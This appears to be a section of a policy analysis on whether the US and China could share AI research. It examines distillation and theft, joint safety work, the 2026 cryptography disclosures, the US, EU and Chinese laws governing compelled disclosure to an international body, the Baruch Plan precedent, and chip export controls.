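These results hold only for some values of the costs and probabilities. In each version, only one side can't see what the other is doing, so neither version shows what would happen if both had to rely on trust. The draft makes a good case that an agreement could survive imperfect inspection, but it doesn't show that the United States and China could do without any inspection.

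Information is more useful here because states can respond to what they learn. Stafford and Trager add that in the 2013 model, teams know exactly how much they must do to beat each other. Real developers don't know what it would take to reach a transformative system, so learning that a rival is slightly ahead may not provoke the same rush to cut precautions.

Their historical example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should stop nuclear weapons technology from spreading. Countries without the bomb, including several that American intelligence thought could build one within a decade, wanted something in return for not building one. The final text of 1968 promised them help with peaceful nuclear technology. About 40 countries could now build nuclear weapons, and only nine have done so. But protection by nuclear-armed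 allies also explains some of this restraint, and some studies have found that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to pursue weapons.

The argument supports a much narrower kind of sharing than publication. The leader has to be able to stop sharing if the laggard cheats, which it couldn't do if every new method were public. The laggard also has to let the leader reach the breakthrough first. For China, that would mean giving up the race to the most powerful systems in exchange for older American methods. The AI Futures Project's plan for publication requires no such sacrifice, but the United States would also get less in return for its secrets.

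### How quickly methods spread anyway

A leader that shares its research gives up only the time it would otherwise have kept that research secret. Available estimates suggest that this time is usually short. Mozilla put open-weight models about four months behind closed ones in 2026, and MIRI estimated in its 2025 draft treaty that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if American development stopped. These figures only roughly show how long a method stays secret, because they compare finished models. A company may know a method for months before it has enough chips to use it, or may reach the same performance by another route.

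One way to catch up is distillation, in which a developer sends a strong model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), Helen Toner, who leads CSET and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, described how distillation works and how much Chinese companies appear to rely on it. Companies often distill their own models to produce cheaper versions, as Google does for its Gemini Flash series, and academics use distillation for research. The American companies object when a competitor uses it to build a rival product, which their terms of service forbid.

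Anthropic reported that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its models. That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account, few enough for many to pass as ordinary customers. OpenAI and Google have reported similar campaigns.

Distillation lets a developer shorten or skip some stages of its own training, but it doesn't provide the original model or reveal how that model was trained. Toner thinks distillation is unlikely to be the main reason Chinese companies are so close behind. She warns Congress against assuming that their progress depends on theft, because their researchers are also inventive. Public evidence doesn't show how much distillation helps.

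Training methods spread in simpler ways. Toner points out that an algorithmic secret may be only a few sentences long, and researchers often carry such secrets with them when they change jobs. Companies have also lost secrets to theft. In 2023 an attacker stole details of OpenAI's technology from its internal messages. In January 2026 a court convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage for taking confidential files, many of them about Google's AI chips. In April hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American developers.

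This weakens the claim that secrecy protects a long lead. It also weakens part of the case for publication, because if methods spread quickly anyway, rivals already get much of what a sharing rule would give them. The AI Futures Project guesses that publication and a closed site with free movement of staff differ by only about 20 percentage points of algorithmic progress.

Averages may be misleading, however, because an unusual discovery made by only one company could stay secret for much longer. In *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper based partly on interviews with national security experts, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) treat the speed at which capabilities spread as an open question. They say the answer depends partly on how much computing power and research it takes to reach important levels of ability, and how quickly the cost falls.

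Toner opposes forcing American companies to disclose information that would damage their competitiveness. But she thinks they could, with little damage, disclose the results of capability and risk tests, the goals they train their models to pursue, their reasons for thinking their precautions are sufficient, and how far AI has automated their research. She also wants legal protection for whistleblowers. She notes that even disclosing training recipes to a secure government office adds less risk than it may seem to, because spies can already attack the companies that hold them.

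### Which safety research rivals could share

Toner's list consists mostly of information about models. Sharing safety research with a rival country is more complicated, because the work itself may reveal something useful. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, examine four areas in which governments or researchers have already begun or proposed joint work. They ask whether cooperation would:

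- advance the most powerful AI anywhere, as some safety techniques also make models more useful
- help the rival catch up or get ahead
- expose other national secrets, such as weaknesses in a power grid
- give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software

They judge verification and common protocols easier than shared infrastructure and evaluations. They do not rank the two areas within each pair.

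| Area | Examples | Main risks of sharing | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Ways to confirm how much computing power a training run used | Exposing details of chips or data centre security; backdoors that let a party fake compliance | Less challenging |
| Protocols | Common safety frameworks, definitions of an incident, security standards for weights | A state or company bends a standard to suit itself | Less challenging |
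| Infrastructure | Testing software, a shared research computing cluster | Misuse of computing power; tools that also speed up capability research | More challenging |
| Evaluations | Methods for testing dangerous abilities | Techniques that bring out a model's full ability; sensitive knowledge about cyberattacks or weapons | More challenging |

Sharing evaluation methods can help rivals much more than sharing test results, which are among the least valuable things a developer holds. Researchers trying to get the best performance from a model found that asking it to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers to many questions, and developers have since built that instruction into some products. A rival that learned a similar technique through joint testing could use it to improve its own models. A good test of a dangerous ability also gives anyone trying to develop that ability a way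 to measure progress.

The risks vary a lot within each area. Two countries could jointly test whether models produce false or biased answers without revealing much, while joint tests of cyberattack skills might require them to discuss their own defences. Writing common testing software would be safer than sharing a large computing cluster, which a partner might use for something else. Developers could reduce the risk of backdoors in verification tools by publishing the code and paying outsiders to find flaws.

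In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Both countries wanted to avoid an accidental war, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. An AI safety method would meet that standard if a developer could explain it without revealing how it trains its most capable models.

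Bucknall and colleagues ranked the areas by judgement, based on discussion and examples. They did not measure how much any exchange would help a rival, or compare the areas by how much safer cooperation would make AI. Protocols rank well partly because they mostly contain what everybody already knows, so sharing them may also achieve less. The four areas leave out a lot of research into how to train models to behave well, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback.

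Since 2017, American AI safety researchers have written more papers with colleagues in China than in any other foreign country, although they write most of their papers without foreign colleagues. The American and Chinese governments have cooperated much less. Voluntary academic work is therefore a place to start, but it is little evidence of whether either government would accept a legal duty to share.

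### The dispute over cryptography findings

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each used AI models to find weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. A government would have strong reasons to keep such research from its rivals, and the attacks remain secret. People disagree about whether the US government tried to stop the research and whether stopping it would have helped.

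*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that discussions between the companies and the government began in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal AI testing centre that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics relevant to breaking encryption. They had not broken it but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. VandeHei reports that the administration asked them to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China could steal it, and that it is unclear whether all of them complied.

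On 3 December, The New York Times reported a similar request. The NSA wanted OpenAI and Anthropic to halt cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). On 8 December, the NSA disputed reports that it had asked for a pause (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

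The government had already issued a public warning on 2 December, but its agencies described the danger differently. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) notes that the NSA, in its own notice, called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. In a joint statement, three federal bodies, including the NSA, found no immediate and widespread threat.

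Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI published a joint statement saying they had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. They said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. According to Anthropic (2026), the flaws are in the underlying mathematics and pose no immediate threat to the public. They do not affect the American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. The companies have restricted access to the findings and will not publish their methods. They are also strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks.

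The developers argued that testing their models before release gives defenders time to act, and they did not announce a pause. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner at MIT. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that cryptographers make a system stronger by trying to break it. Goldwasser favours careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories. If American researchers stop looking, others may find the same weaknesses and tell no one.

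Two companies found weaknesses independently, which supports her argument. A thief or a former employee might pass on a training recipe, but others can discover a flaw in mathematics without a leak. The support is limited because both companies have some of the world's strongest models, and neither has said whether they found the same flaws. Mozilla's four-month estimate also compares released models, so an open-weight model that can match these unreleased ones may be more than four months away.

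Even a few months' delay would be valuable. Both companies plan to finish moving their systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, and most organisations will probably take longer. Keeping the attacks secret therefore protects people while they change their systems. Pausing research would protect them less, because it would not fix existing weaknesses and could leave defenders unaware of others. The intelligence officials' fear of theft is therefore a better reason to guard the work closely than to stop it.

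The case is difficult for every plan to share research with rivals. Immediate publication would have given attackers the methods before most people could protect themselves, so the AI Futures Project would have to treat such findings as sensitive and keep them secured. Even under a confidential system, foreign inspectors inside the companies could have learned of them. Sharing only with the home government is also a problem, because the NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, and other countries have reason to worry about what it does with a weakness it learns about first.

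An international rule could require a developer to warn every government promptly that a system is unsafe and to recommend a replacement, without revealing the attack. The companies' joint statement provides part of such a warning, but it doesn't name the algorithm, so a foreign bank can't use it to work out which of its systems are most at risk. Naming the algorithm would help the bank set priorities, but it would also show a rival's researchers where to look for the attack.

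## Legal obstacles to compelled disclosure

If the US government ordered an American developer to give an unpublished training method to an international body with Chinese members, the developer could cite many laws against the order, but few would permanently forbid the disclosure. Some would require the government to compensate the developer, and others would block the disclosure only until Congress or a federal agency changed the rules.

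### Who could give the order

A US president couldn't compel disclosure alone. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Harry Truman from seizing steel mills without authority from Congress, and a demand for a company's secrets would need that authority too. President Joe Biden relied on a limited form of it in 2023, when he issued an executive order under the Defense Production Act of 1950 that made developers report large training runs to the federal government. The order never required anyone to send information abroad, and Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025.

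The United States could join a binding agreement in several ways. The Constitution lets the president ratify a treaty if two thirds of the senators present approve it, which means 67 votes when all 100 attend. Congress can instead approve an agreement by a majority in both houses, although opponents in the Senate can usually force a 60-vote threshold. Congress has approved most modern trade deals this way, as well as the first agreement limiting American and Soviet nuclear missiles, in 1972. A president can also sign an agreement without asking Congress, but can't use it to impose new duties on companies unless existing law supports them.

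Even a ratified treaty might not bind the developer. Many treaties commit the United States to other countries without creating rules that American courts will enforce. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that such a treaty needs a statute to take effect at home, and that the president can't make it enforceable alone. Each decision by the international body would raise the same problem. In 2006 a federal appeals court refused to enforce a decision by the members of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, because Congress had not made such decisions part of American law. Congress would probably have to authorise an American agency to order the developer to disclose a method when the international body asked for it.

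New legislation would be enough to overcome this barrier, but every version of the order would need it. The statute would also have to authorize the agency to pass the method on, because the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's secrets without legal authority.

### Whether the government would have to pay

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to compensate owners when it takes private property for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that this protection covers trade secrets if state law treats them as property. Monsanto had spent over $23.6 million on the health, safety and environmental data it needed to register its pesticides with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which it had to do before selling them. A 1978 law let the EPA disclose much of the data and rely on it when a competitor applied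 to sell a similar product.

The justices agreed that disclosure would destroy Monsanto's property right, even though the company could still use the data, because the right's value lay in keeping the data from competitors. But Monsanto could claim compensation only if it had reasonably expected secrecy when it submitted each item, which depended on the law at the time.

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law provided | Would disclosure be a taking? |
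|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | No promise of secrecy | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | A promise to keep designated trade secrets confidential | Yes, if it broke the promise and the company received too little compensation |
| From 1 October 1978 | Notice that the EPA could disclose much of the data | No |

An AI law would therefore cost the government least if it specified in advance which methods developers would have to disclose and who would see them. Developers would have a stronger claim to compensation for methods they had invented before the law took effect. Congress would also have to offer something in return, because the Supreme Court treated Monsanto's disclosure as given in exchange for permission to sell pesticides. In a 2015 case about raisins, the justices declined to extend this reasoning to ordinary farm produce. A licence to sell a frontier model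 looks more like a pesticide registration, because the model might help someone build a weapon. But a developer that used a model only internally would not need a sales licence, so the government could not require disclosure in exchange for one.

A Massachusetts tobacco law shows what can go wrong without an exchange of this kind. The law, at issue in the First Circuit's *Philip Morris Incorporated v. Reilly* (2002), required manufacturers to tell the state every additive in each brand of cigarettes, snuff or chewing tobacco, in order of quantity. The state could publish a list if doing so "could reduce risks to public health". The companies had spent millions developing their formulas, and some had tried and failed to copy their rivals' products by chemical analysis. Published lists would have made copying much easier.

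Two of the three judges blocked the Massachusetts law, though for different reasons. The lead opinion distinguished the case from Monsanto's because Monsanto had chosen to submit its data under known rules, while Massachusetts was trying to make tobacco companies hand over secrets they had never submitted, with no lasting promise of confidentiality. The same companies were already giving Texas the ingredients of each brand and had never challenged that requirement, because Texas didn't publish lists that were trade secrets. This is good evidence that developers would resist confidential disclosure less than publication.

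The tobacco companies won an injunction, but an AI developer probably couldn't get one against the federal government on takings grounds. In Monsanto's case, the Supreme Court overturned an injunction because the company could sue the United States for compensation instead. The takings rule therefore makes compelled disclosure expensive for the government but doesn't forbid it.

The compensation the government owed would depend on who saw the developer's method. A company doesn't lose its trade secret by sharing it with people who have to protect it, so the government might owe little if the international body kept the method confidential. If competitors got it, the government might owe the value of the developer's lost lead. Congress addressed a similar risk in a 1978 pesticide law, which barred the EPA from giving data to representatives of foreign or multinational pesticide companies without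 the submitter's consent. An AI statute could likewise give international inspectors access but exclude anyone who worked for another developer.

Recent decisions have been less favourable to companies. In *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), the Ninth Circuit rejected a general challenge to an Oregon law that makes drug companies report on their prices and lets the state publish trade secrets when the public interest requires it. The court found that neither the economic harm, the companies' reasonable expectations nor the character of the government's action supported the claim. One judge stressed that Oregon's trade secret law had long contained a public interest exception. The state had never used the exception against a drug company. PhRMA (2026), the industry's trade association, has asked the Supreme Court to review the decision.

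Elon Musk's company xAI has brought a similar challenge to California's AB 2013, which since 1 January 2026 has required developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data. The summary covers 12 topics, such as where the data came from and whether it was licensed or includes personal information. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, doubts that such a summary would reveal a real trade secret. For example, a developer can say that it filtered its data without explaining how.

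A federal judge refused to suspend California's AI training-transparency law in March. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's complaint about the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals", and PPC Land describes the takings claim as too abstract. The ruling would be little help to a government that wanted a complete training method, because the developer could point to the exact instructions it had to hand over. Hattingh notes that companies can protect specific instructions as trade secrets more easily than general descriptions.

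### Whether disclosure is compelled speech

xAI also argues that California is forcing it to speak, in violation of the First Amendment. This is a more serious threat to a disclosure law, because a court that agreed would block the law, and the government couldn't solve the problem by paying. A treaty wouldn't help either, since treaties can't override constitutional rights.

Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, explain the tests a court might apply:

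- Strict scrutiny is the usual test when the government dictates what someone has to say. The law must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws pass.
- Intermediate scrutiny applies to commercial speech. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.
- *Zauderer* review, named after a case about a lawyer's advertisements, is the easiest to pass. It allows factual and uncontroversial disclosures that are reasonably related to a substantial interest, unless they are unduly burdensome.

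The judge in xAI's case decided that the summaries California requires were probably commercial speech, because they help people compare AI products. The judge applied intermediate scrutiny and found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, but said it might still do so as the case developed. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, which heard the case on 18 November. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the court had not ruled by 28 November. The law remains in force, and the judge has paused the rest of the case. The appeal will settle only whether to suspend enforcement of the law against xAI for now.

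At the appeal hearing, one of the judges asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. xAI says even a partial list of sources could show its rivals what data to collect. California replies that the company hasn't identified any secret it would have to publish. In its brief for the appeal, *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), the Knight Institute asks for a relaxed test for laws that give the public accurate information about commercial products.

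Other recent cases suggest that companies are more successful in challenging requirements to express a judgement than requirements to report facts. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that made social media companies report on how they handled hate speech and misinformation. But it upheld Oregon's drug price reporting requirements under intermediate scrutiny, according to FindLaw. It has also let California require companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, while temporarily blocking requirements to report indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk (Law360, *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*). The distinction isn't firm, since one judge in the Oregon case would have struck down part of the drug law as compelled non-commercial speech.

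A training method consists mostly of facts, which helps the government defend compelled disclosure under the First Amendment. But a confidential report to an international body doesn't help customers compare products, so a court might not treat it as commercial speech and might apply strict scrutiny. The government would then argue that preventing a catastrophe is a compelling interest and that confidentiality makes the requirement as narrow as possible. This argument is fairly strong, especially because companies have long given regulators secret formulas and financial records. A duty to publish nearly everything would be much harder to defend, because a judge could ask why disclosure to inspectors alone wouldn't be enough. The First Amendment could therefore forbid compulsory publication, but it probably allows a well-drafted duty to disclose in confidence.

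### What inspectors would need to enter

If a developer hands over an incomplete method, the international body might want to check it against the company's records. The Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. A demand for specified documents is usually lawful if it is relevant and limited and the company can seek review from a neutral decision-maker before facing a penalty. Entering the company's building without consent normally requires a warrant. The Supreme Court has made an exception for a few closely regulated trades, including mining and gun dealing, but has never applied it to AI development.

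The United States had to decide when inspectors could enter private sites without the owner's consent before it admitted international chemical weapons inspectors. When the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, it required warrants for such inspections, and Congress set detailed rules by statute the next year. The government first asks the owner for permission. If the owner refuses, officials need an administrative warrant for a routine inspection of a declared plant, which a judge can grant because the plant falls under a general inspection scheme, and a criminal search warrant based on probable cause for a challenge inspection of a suspicious site.

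An AI statute could copy these rules. Inspections would then comply with the Fourth Amendment as long as a judge approved entry whenever a company refused it. Routine warrants would be enough for inspecting known developers. Inspectors looking for a covert project would have more trouble getting a warrant, because a suspicion based on another country's secret intelligence might not persuade an American judge.

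AI negotiators would probably argue about other parts of the 1998 statute. It keeps inspectors away from research data unless the convention requires access, but research is the main thing an AI inspector would want to see. It also lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. Other countries could claim the same right, and China would surely want it if the United States had it. Companies can't sue the international inspectorate, but the statute lets them sue the US government if an inspector's actions take their property without compensation.

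### Why publishing can be easier than sharing in confidence

Export controls could block the disclosure even if Congress had authorised it, unless the statute or the Commerce Department made an exception. The Export Administration Regulations cover technical information as well as goods. Under the deemed export rule, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. Letting a Chinese inspector read a controlled method in a secure room in San Francisco would therefore count as an export to China, even if no copy left the room.

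Whether the developer needed a licence would depend on what the method contained. The regulations restrict the transfer to China of much of the know-how for designing and making advanced chips, so a training method that revealed such details could need a licence. General instructions for training a language model have usually fallen outside the specific controls. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule to control the weights of the most capable closed models, but not training recipes. The Trump administration announced in May that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

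Who receives the technology can create a separate licence requirement. Companies need permission to send almost any unpublished technology to an organisation on the US Commerce Department's Entity List. The department added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a leading Chinese research institute, in March 2025. An international body that drew its Chinese experts from listed institutes would therefore have difficulty getting unpublished American methods.

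These export controls generally don't apply to published information, which anyone can obtain and pass on without restriction. If the method contained controlled technology, the developer would need a licence to show it in confidence to a Chinese inspector, but not to post it publicly online. The regulations also exclude fundamental research, but only when the researchers are free to publish the results, so a company that keeps its method secret can't rely on this exclusion.

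Filtered transparency would face this problem, but total research transparency would not. That is a poor reason to prefer publication, because the government could change the regulations. They already contain an exception for supplying the international nuclear and chemical weapons inspectorates, and the Commerce Department could write a similar one for AI inspectors, probably without new legislation. Until it did, the regulations would forbid only some confidential disclosures.

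### When developers share with each other

American antitrust law would hardly affect a disclosure order. The Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict trade, and a company that obeys a legal order hasn't made an agreement with a rival. The antitrust risk arises when the international body brings developers together to exchange research or decide jointly which methods to stop using.

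Under antitrust law, courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal without considering the companies' reasons. They judge most others by the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, applies these rules to several ways of pausing dangerous research. A company that pauses on its own runs little legal risk, but a contract between developers to pause together could look like an illegal limit on output. Having one auditor tell them all when to stop reduces that risk only a little, because one company's failed test would still hold back its competitors. Companies don't violate antitrust law if the law requires them to pause.

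Felstead thinks courts would probably accept most joint testing and incident sharing. Exchanges become more dangerous if they include release dates, prices or product plans, because competitors could use these to coordinate. But the cost of an investigation can deter companies even if they would win, and private plaintiffs bring most antitrust suits. The paper proposes four remedies:

- Congress could widen the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which guarantees the rule of reason for joint research and can limit damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. The act doesn't cover limits on output, so Felstead would add a narrow exception for temporary safety pauses.
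- Congress could exempt exchanges of information about frontier AI risks. A 2015 law did this for cybersecurity threats, and the Law Reform Institute has drafted an AI version.
- The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could replace the guidelines on collaboration that they withdrew in December 2024, and include a safe harbour for AI safety research.
- Developers could ask the Justice Department to review a plan in advance. It may say that it doesn't intend to sue, but it can change its mind later, and private plaintiffs can still sue.

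The exemption would give companies the most certainty, and Felstead sees considerable merit in it. It would need careful wording, because safety research overlaps with capability research. Two developers might claim that they needed to exchange their best training recipes to investigate a risk, and use the exemption to shut out a smaller competitor. None of these remedies would bind European or Chinese competition authorities, so an international exchange would need their approval or similar exemptions abroad.

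### What international and European law allow

The main global rules on trade secrets are in the TRIPS agreement, the World Trade Organization's treaty on intellectual property. Article 39 requires members to let companies prevent others from obtaining or using their secrets in ways "contrary to honest commercial practices". A regulator's lawful demand for information doesn't obviously break that rule, although letting a state-owned competitor use the information might. The article doesn't mention AI, but it gives more specific protection to test data for new drugs and farm chemicals. Governments must protect this data from unfair commercial use and may disclose it only if that is necessary to protect the public or if they prevent such use.

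Governments could also use the security exception in TRIPS, Article 73, to resist or justify compelled disclosure. A government can refuse to reveal information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests, so the United States could cite the exception to keep a method from China. Members may also act on their UN Charter obligations to maintain international peace and security, which could support sharing if the Security Council required it. The exception also covers emergencies in international relations, but WTO panels have insisted on reviewing whether an emergency exists. TRIPS probably wouldn't forbid a disclosure order, and only a government could bring a case under the agreement.

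Some newer trade agreements are stricter. The agreement between the United States, Canada and Mexico generally stops each country from demanding source code, or the algorithms expressed in it, as a condition of letting another member's company sell software. It makes an exception for regulators carrying out a specific investigation or inspection, if they protect the code from unauthorised disclosure. Canada could probably use this exception to inspect an American developer for a particular reason, but a standing duty to hand over every new method would be harder to justify.

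A developer couldn't use an investment treaty against its own government, but its foreign shareholders might. Singapore's trade agreement with the United States, for example, lets investors take claims to arbitration, and Singapore's sovereign wealth fund GIC has invested in Anthropic. The United States and China have no such treaty. Tribunals usually give governments some freedom to protect the public. Philip Morris lost a claim against Uruguay over cigarette packaging rules in 2016, partly because the tribunal accepted the rules as a legitimate health measure. Many American treaties also have a broad security exception, so these claims would add legal costs and some risk of compensation without preventing disclosure.

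Trade secret law would pose fewer obstacles to a similar order against a European developer. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive allows European or national laws that require companies to disclose secrets to public authorities in the public interest. Article 78 of the AI Act requires authorities to protect the trade secrets and source code they receive. It allows the European Commission and member states to share confidential information with foreign regulators when necessary, but only under an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. An international body isn't a foreign country's regulator, so the EU would probably need a new agreement or an amendment to the Act before it could share a training method with one.

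### What Chinese law would require

An agreement would presumably require Chinese developers to disclose their methods too, but several Chinese laws let the government prevent this. Under the revised State Secrets Law, which took effect in May 2024, officials can classify scientific and technical information that affects national security, and nobody may give classified information to foreigners without approval. Under the Data Security Law of 2021, organisations need permission to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies. An international AI inspectorate may not count as either, but a Chinese company would be unlikely to risk giving it data without asking first.

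China's commerce ministry also keeps a list of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. In August 2020, while the US government was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok, the ministry added technology for recommending content to individual users to the list. It could add training methods just as quickly if it wanted to delay a disclosure.

All these rules leave the decision to the Chinese government. It could approve a disclosure to comply with an agreement, and a company would have little chance of blocking it in court. It could also evade the agreement by classifying a method or refusing a licence, without openly rejecting inspection. The US government could also withhold a licence or cite national security, but an American developer could challenge a disclosure order even when its government wanted to comply. The agreement would therefore need to limit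 both governments' use of secrecy laws and set deadlines for their approvals.

Chinese law also affects how well the international body could protect American secrets. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires Chinese organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work. International officials normally promise not to take instructions from any government, but the law makes no explicit exception for Chinese citizens who have made that promise. An American developer could cite this in a compensation claim and argue that its method had lost much of its value as soon as a Chinese official read it.

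## Whether the United States and China could agree and check compliance

The American and Chinese governments could change the laws that restrict disclosure if they wanted an agreement, but each would have to believe that the other was complying. The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem in 1946, when the American government offered to give up its monopoly on atomic weapons in exchange for international control.

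### The Baruch Plan

The offer began as a report published in March 1946 by a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, the head of a federal power agency. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer supplied many of its ideas. The report argued that inspection alone would fail, partly because inspectors who did no research would fall behind the people they were watching. It proposed an international authority that would control the world's uranium mines, run the dangerous plants and do its own research. The authority would spread its plants across several countries, so a government that seized the ones on its territory would not get far ahead of the others.

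Bernard Baruch, a financier President Truman chose for the task, presented the plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June. He kept the authority and its inspectors but added punishments for violators that no member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and give the authority everything it knew about producing atomic energy, in stages. It would dispose of its existing bombs only once the system of control was working.

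Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons, destroy existing ones within three months and exchange scientific information, then discuss controls. The Soviet government refused to give up its veto. It also saw foreign control of its mines and plants as interference in its affairs, and expected the United States and its friends to have a majority in the authority. In December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Security Council could not adopt it over a Soviet veto. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

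Historians disagree about whether a better offer would have succeeded. Some blame Baruch's changes and the two atomic bombs that the United States tested at Bikini that July, during the talks. Acheson thought the changes would make Soviet acceptance almost impossible. David Holloway, drawing on Soviet sources in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), concluded that Stalin would have wanted his own bomb even if the Americans had been more open with him. Barton Bernstein argued that neither government was willing to take the risks the other required.

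American knowledge was also worth less to Stalin than it seemed, because spies had already given him the design of the plutonium bomb. Chinese leaders may be in a similar position. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project assumes that Chinese intelligence has deeply penetrated all the American AI companies, although he admits that little is public. If he is right, the United States would give up less than it appears to by offering to share its methods, but China would also concede less in return.

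Any AI negotiation would probably face the same dispute over the order of steps. The country in the lead wants inspections to work before it gives anything up, but the country behind has little reason to open its sites while the other keeps its advantage.

### What the two governments agreed in 2026

President Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington for three days in late September. Afterwards, both governments announced a channel for communicating about AI-related incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), the summit produced no major breakthroughs, and the one-page Chinese statement gave few details. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the White House also said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial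 intelligence".

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence but not how to define it. The next day, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said both leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xi's 2024 agreement with President Biden was narrower, covering only the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither side has explained how the new agreement will work.

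As the two governments have described them, neither agreement limits how companies train models, opens data centres to foreign inspectors or requires anyone to disclose a method. The incident channel will carry only what each government chooses to report. The military statement covers how armed forces use AI, and compliance would be very hard to check from outside, because a weapon that needs an officer's approval can look exactly like one that doesn't.

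The governments also still disagree about global AI regulation, as Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported on the day they met in Shenzhen. The agreements are useful mainly because officials who are used to telling each other about accidents may find it easier to discuss inspections later.

### Chip controls and the gap in computing power

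The US government tightened its chip controls at about the same time. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence for advanced AI chips in any data centre that supplies significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese developers had been renting chips abroad that they could not import.

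The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, describes renting chips as one of four ways Chinese companies get advanced computing power. They also buy chips that the US government has approved for sale, such as Nvidia's H200. Smugglers bring in others, and foreign factories may make chips for companies that secretly act for Chinese buyers. Rented chips matter a lot. The White House says Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia chips in Thailand, and The Business Times reported in November that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access completely.

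IFP estimates that the United States has about ten times as much AI computing power as China, and that its best models are about eight months ahead. The 2025 shares of computing power that Abecassis and colleagues used imply a ratio of five to one, so these figures are rough. IFP also estimates that American companies and their suppliers make 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as Chinese companies, but sales, smuggling and rentals let China make up part of the difference. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Epoch AI, 2026) puts one of China's largest AI data centres at about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee.

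IFP wants to widen the gap with tighter controls on chips and the machines that make them, which it thinks could raise the American advantage above a hundredfold and add several months to the lead. One industry estimate is that stopping Chinese companies from training on the answers of American models would add about seven more months. In the best case, IFP thinks the lead could exceed two years, which would give the United States more time to manage risks and more leverage in negotiations.

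### Who would gain from sharing

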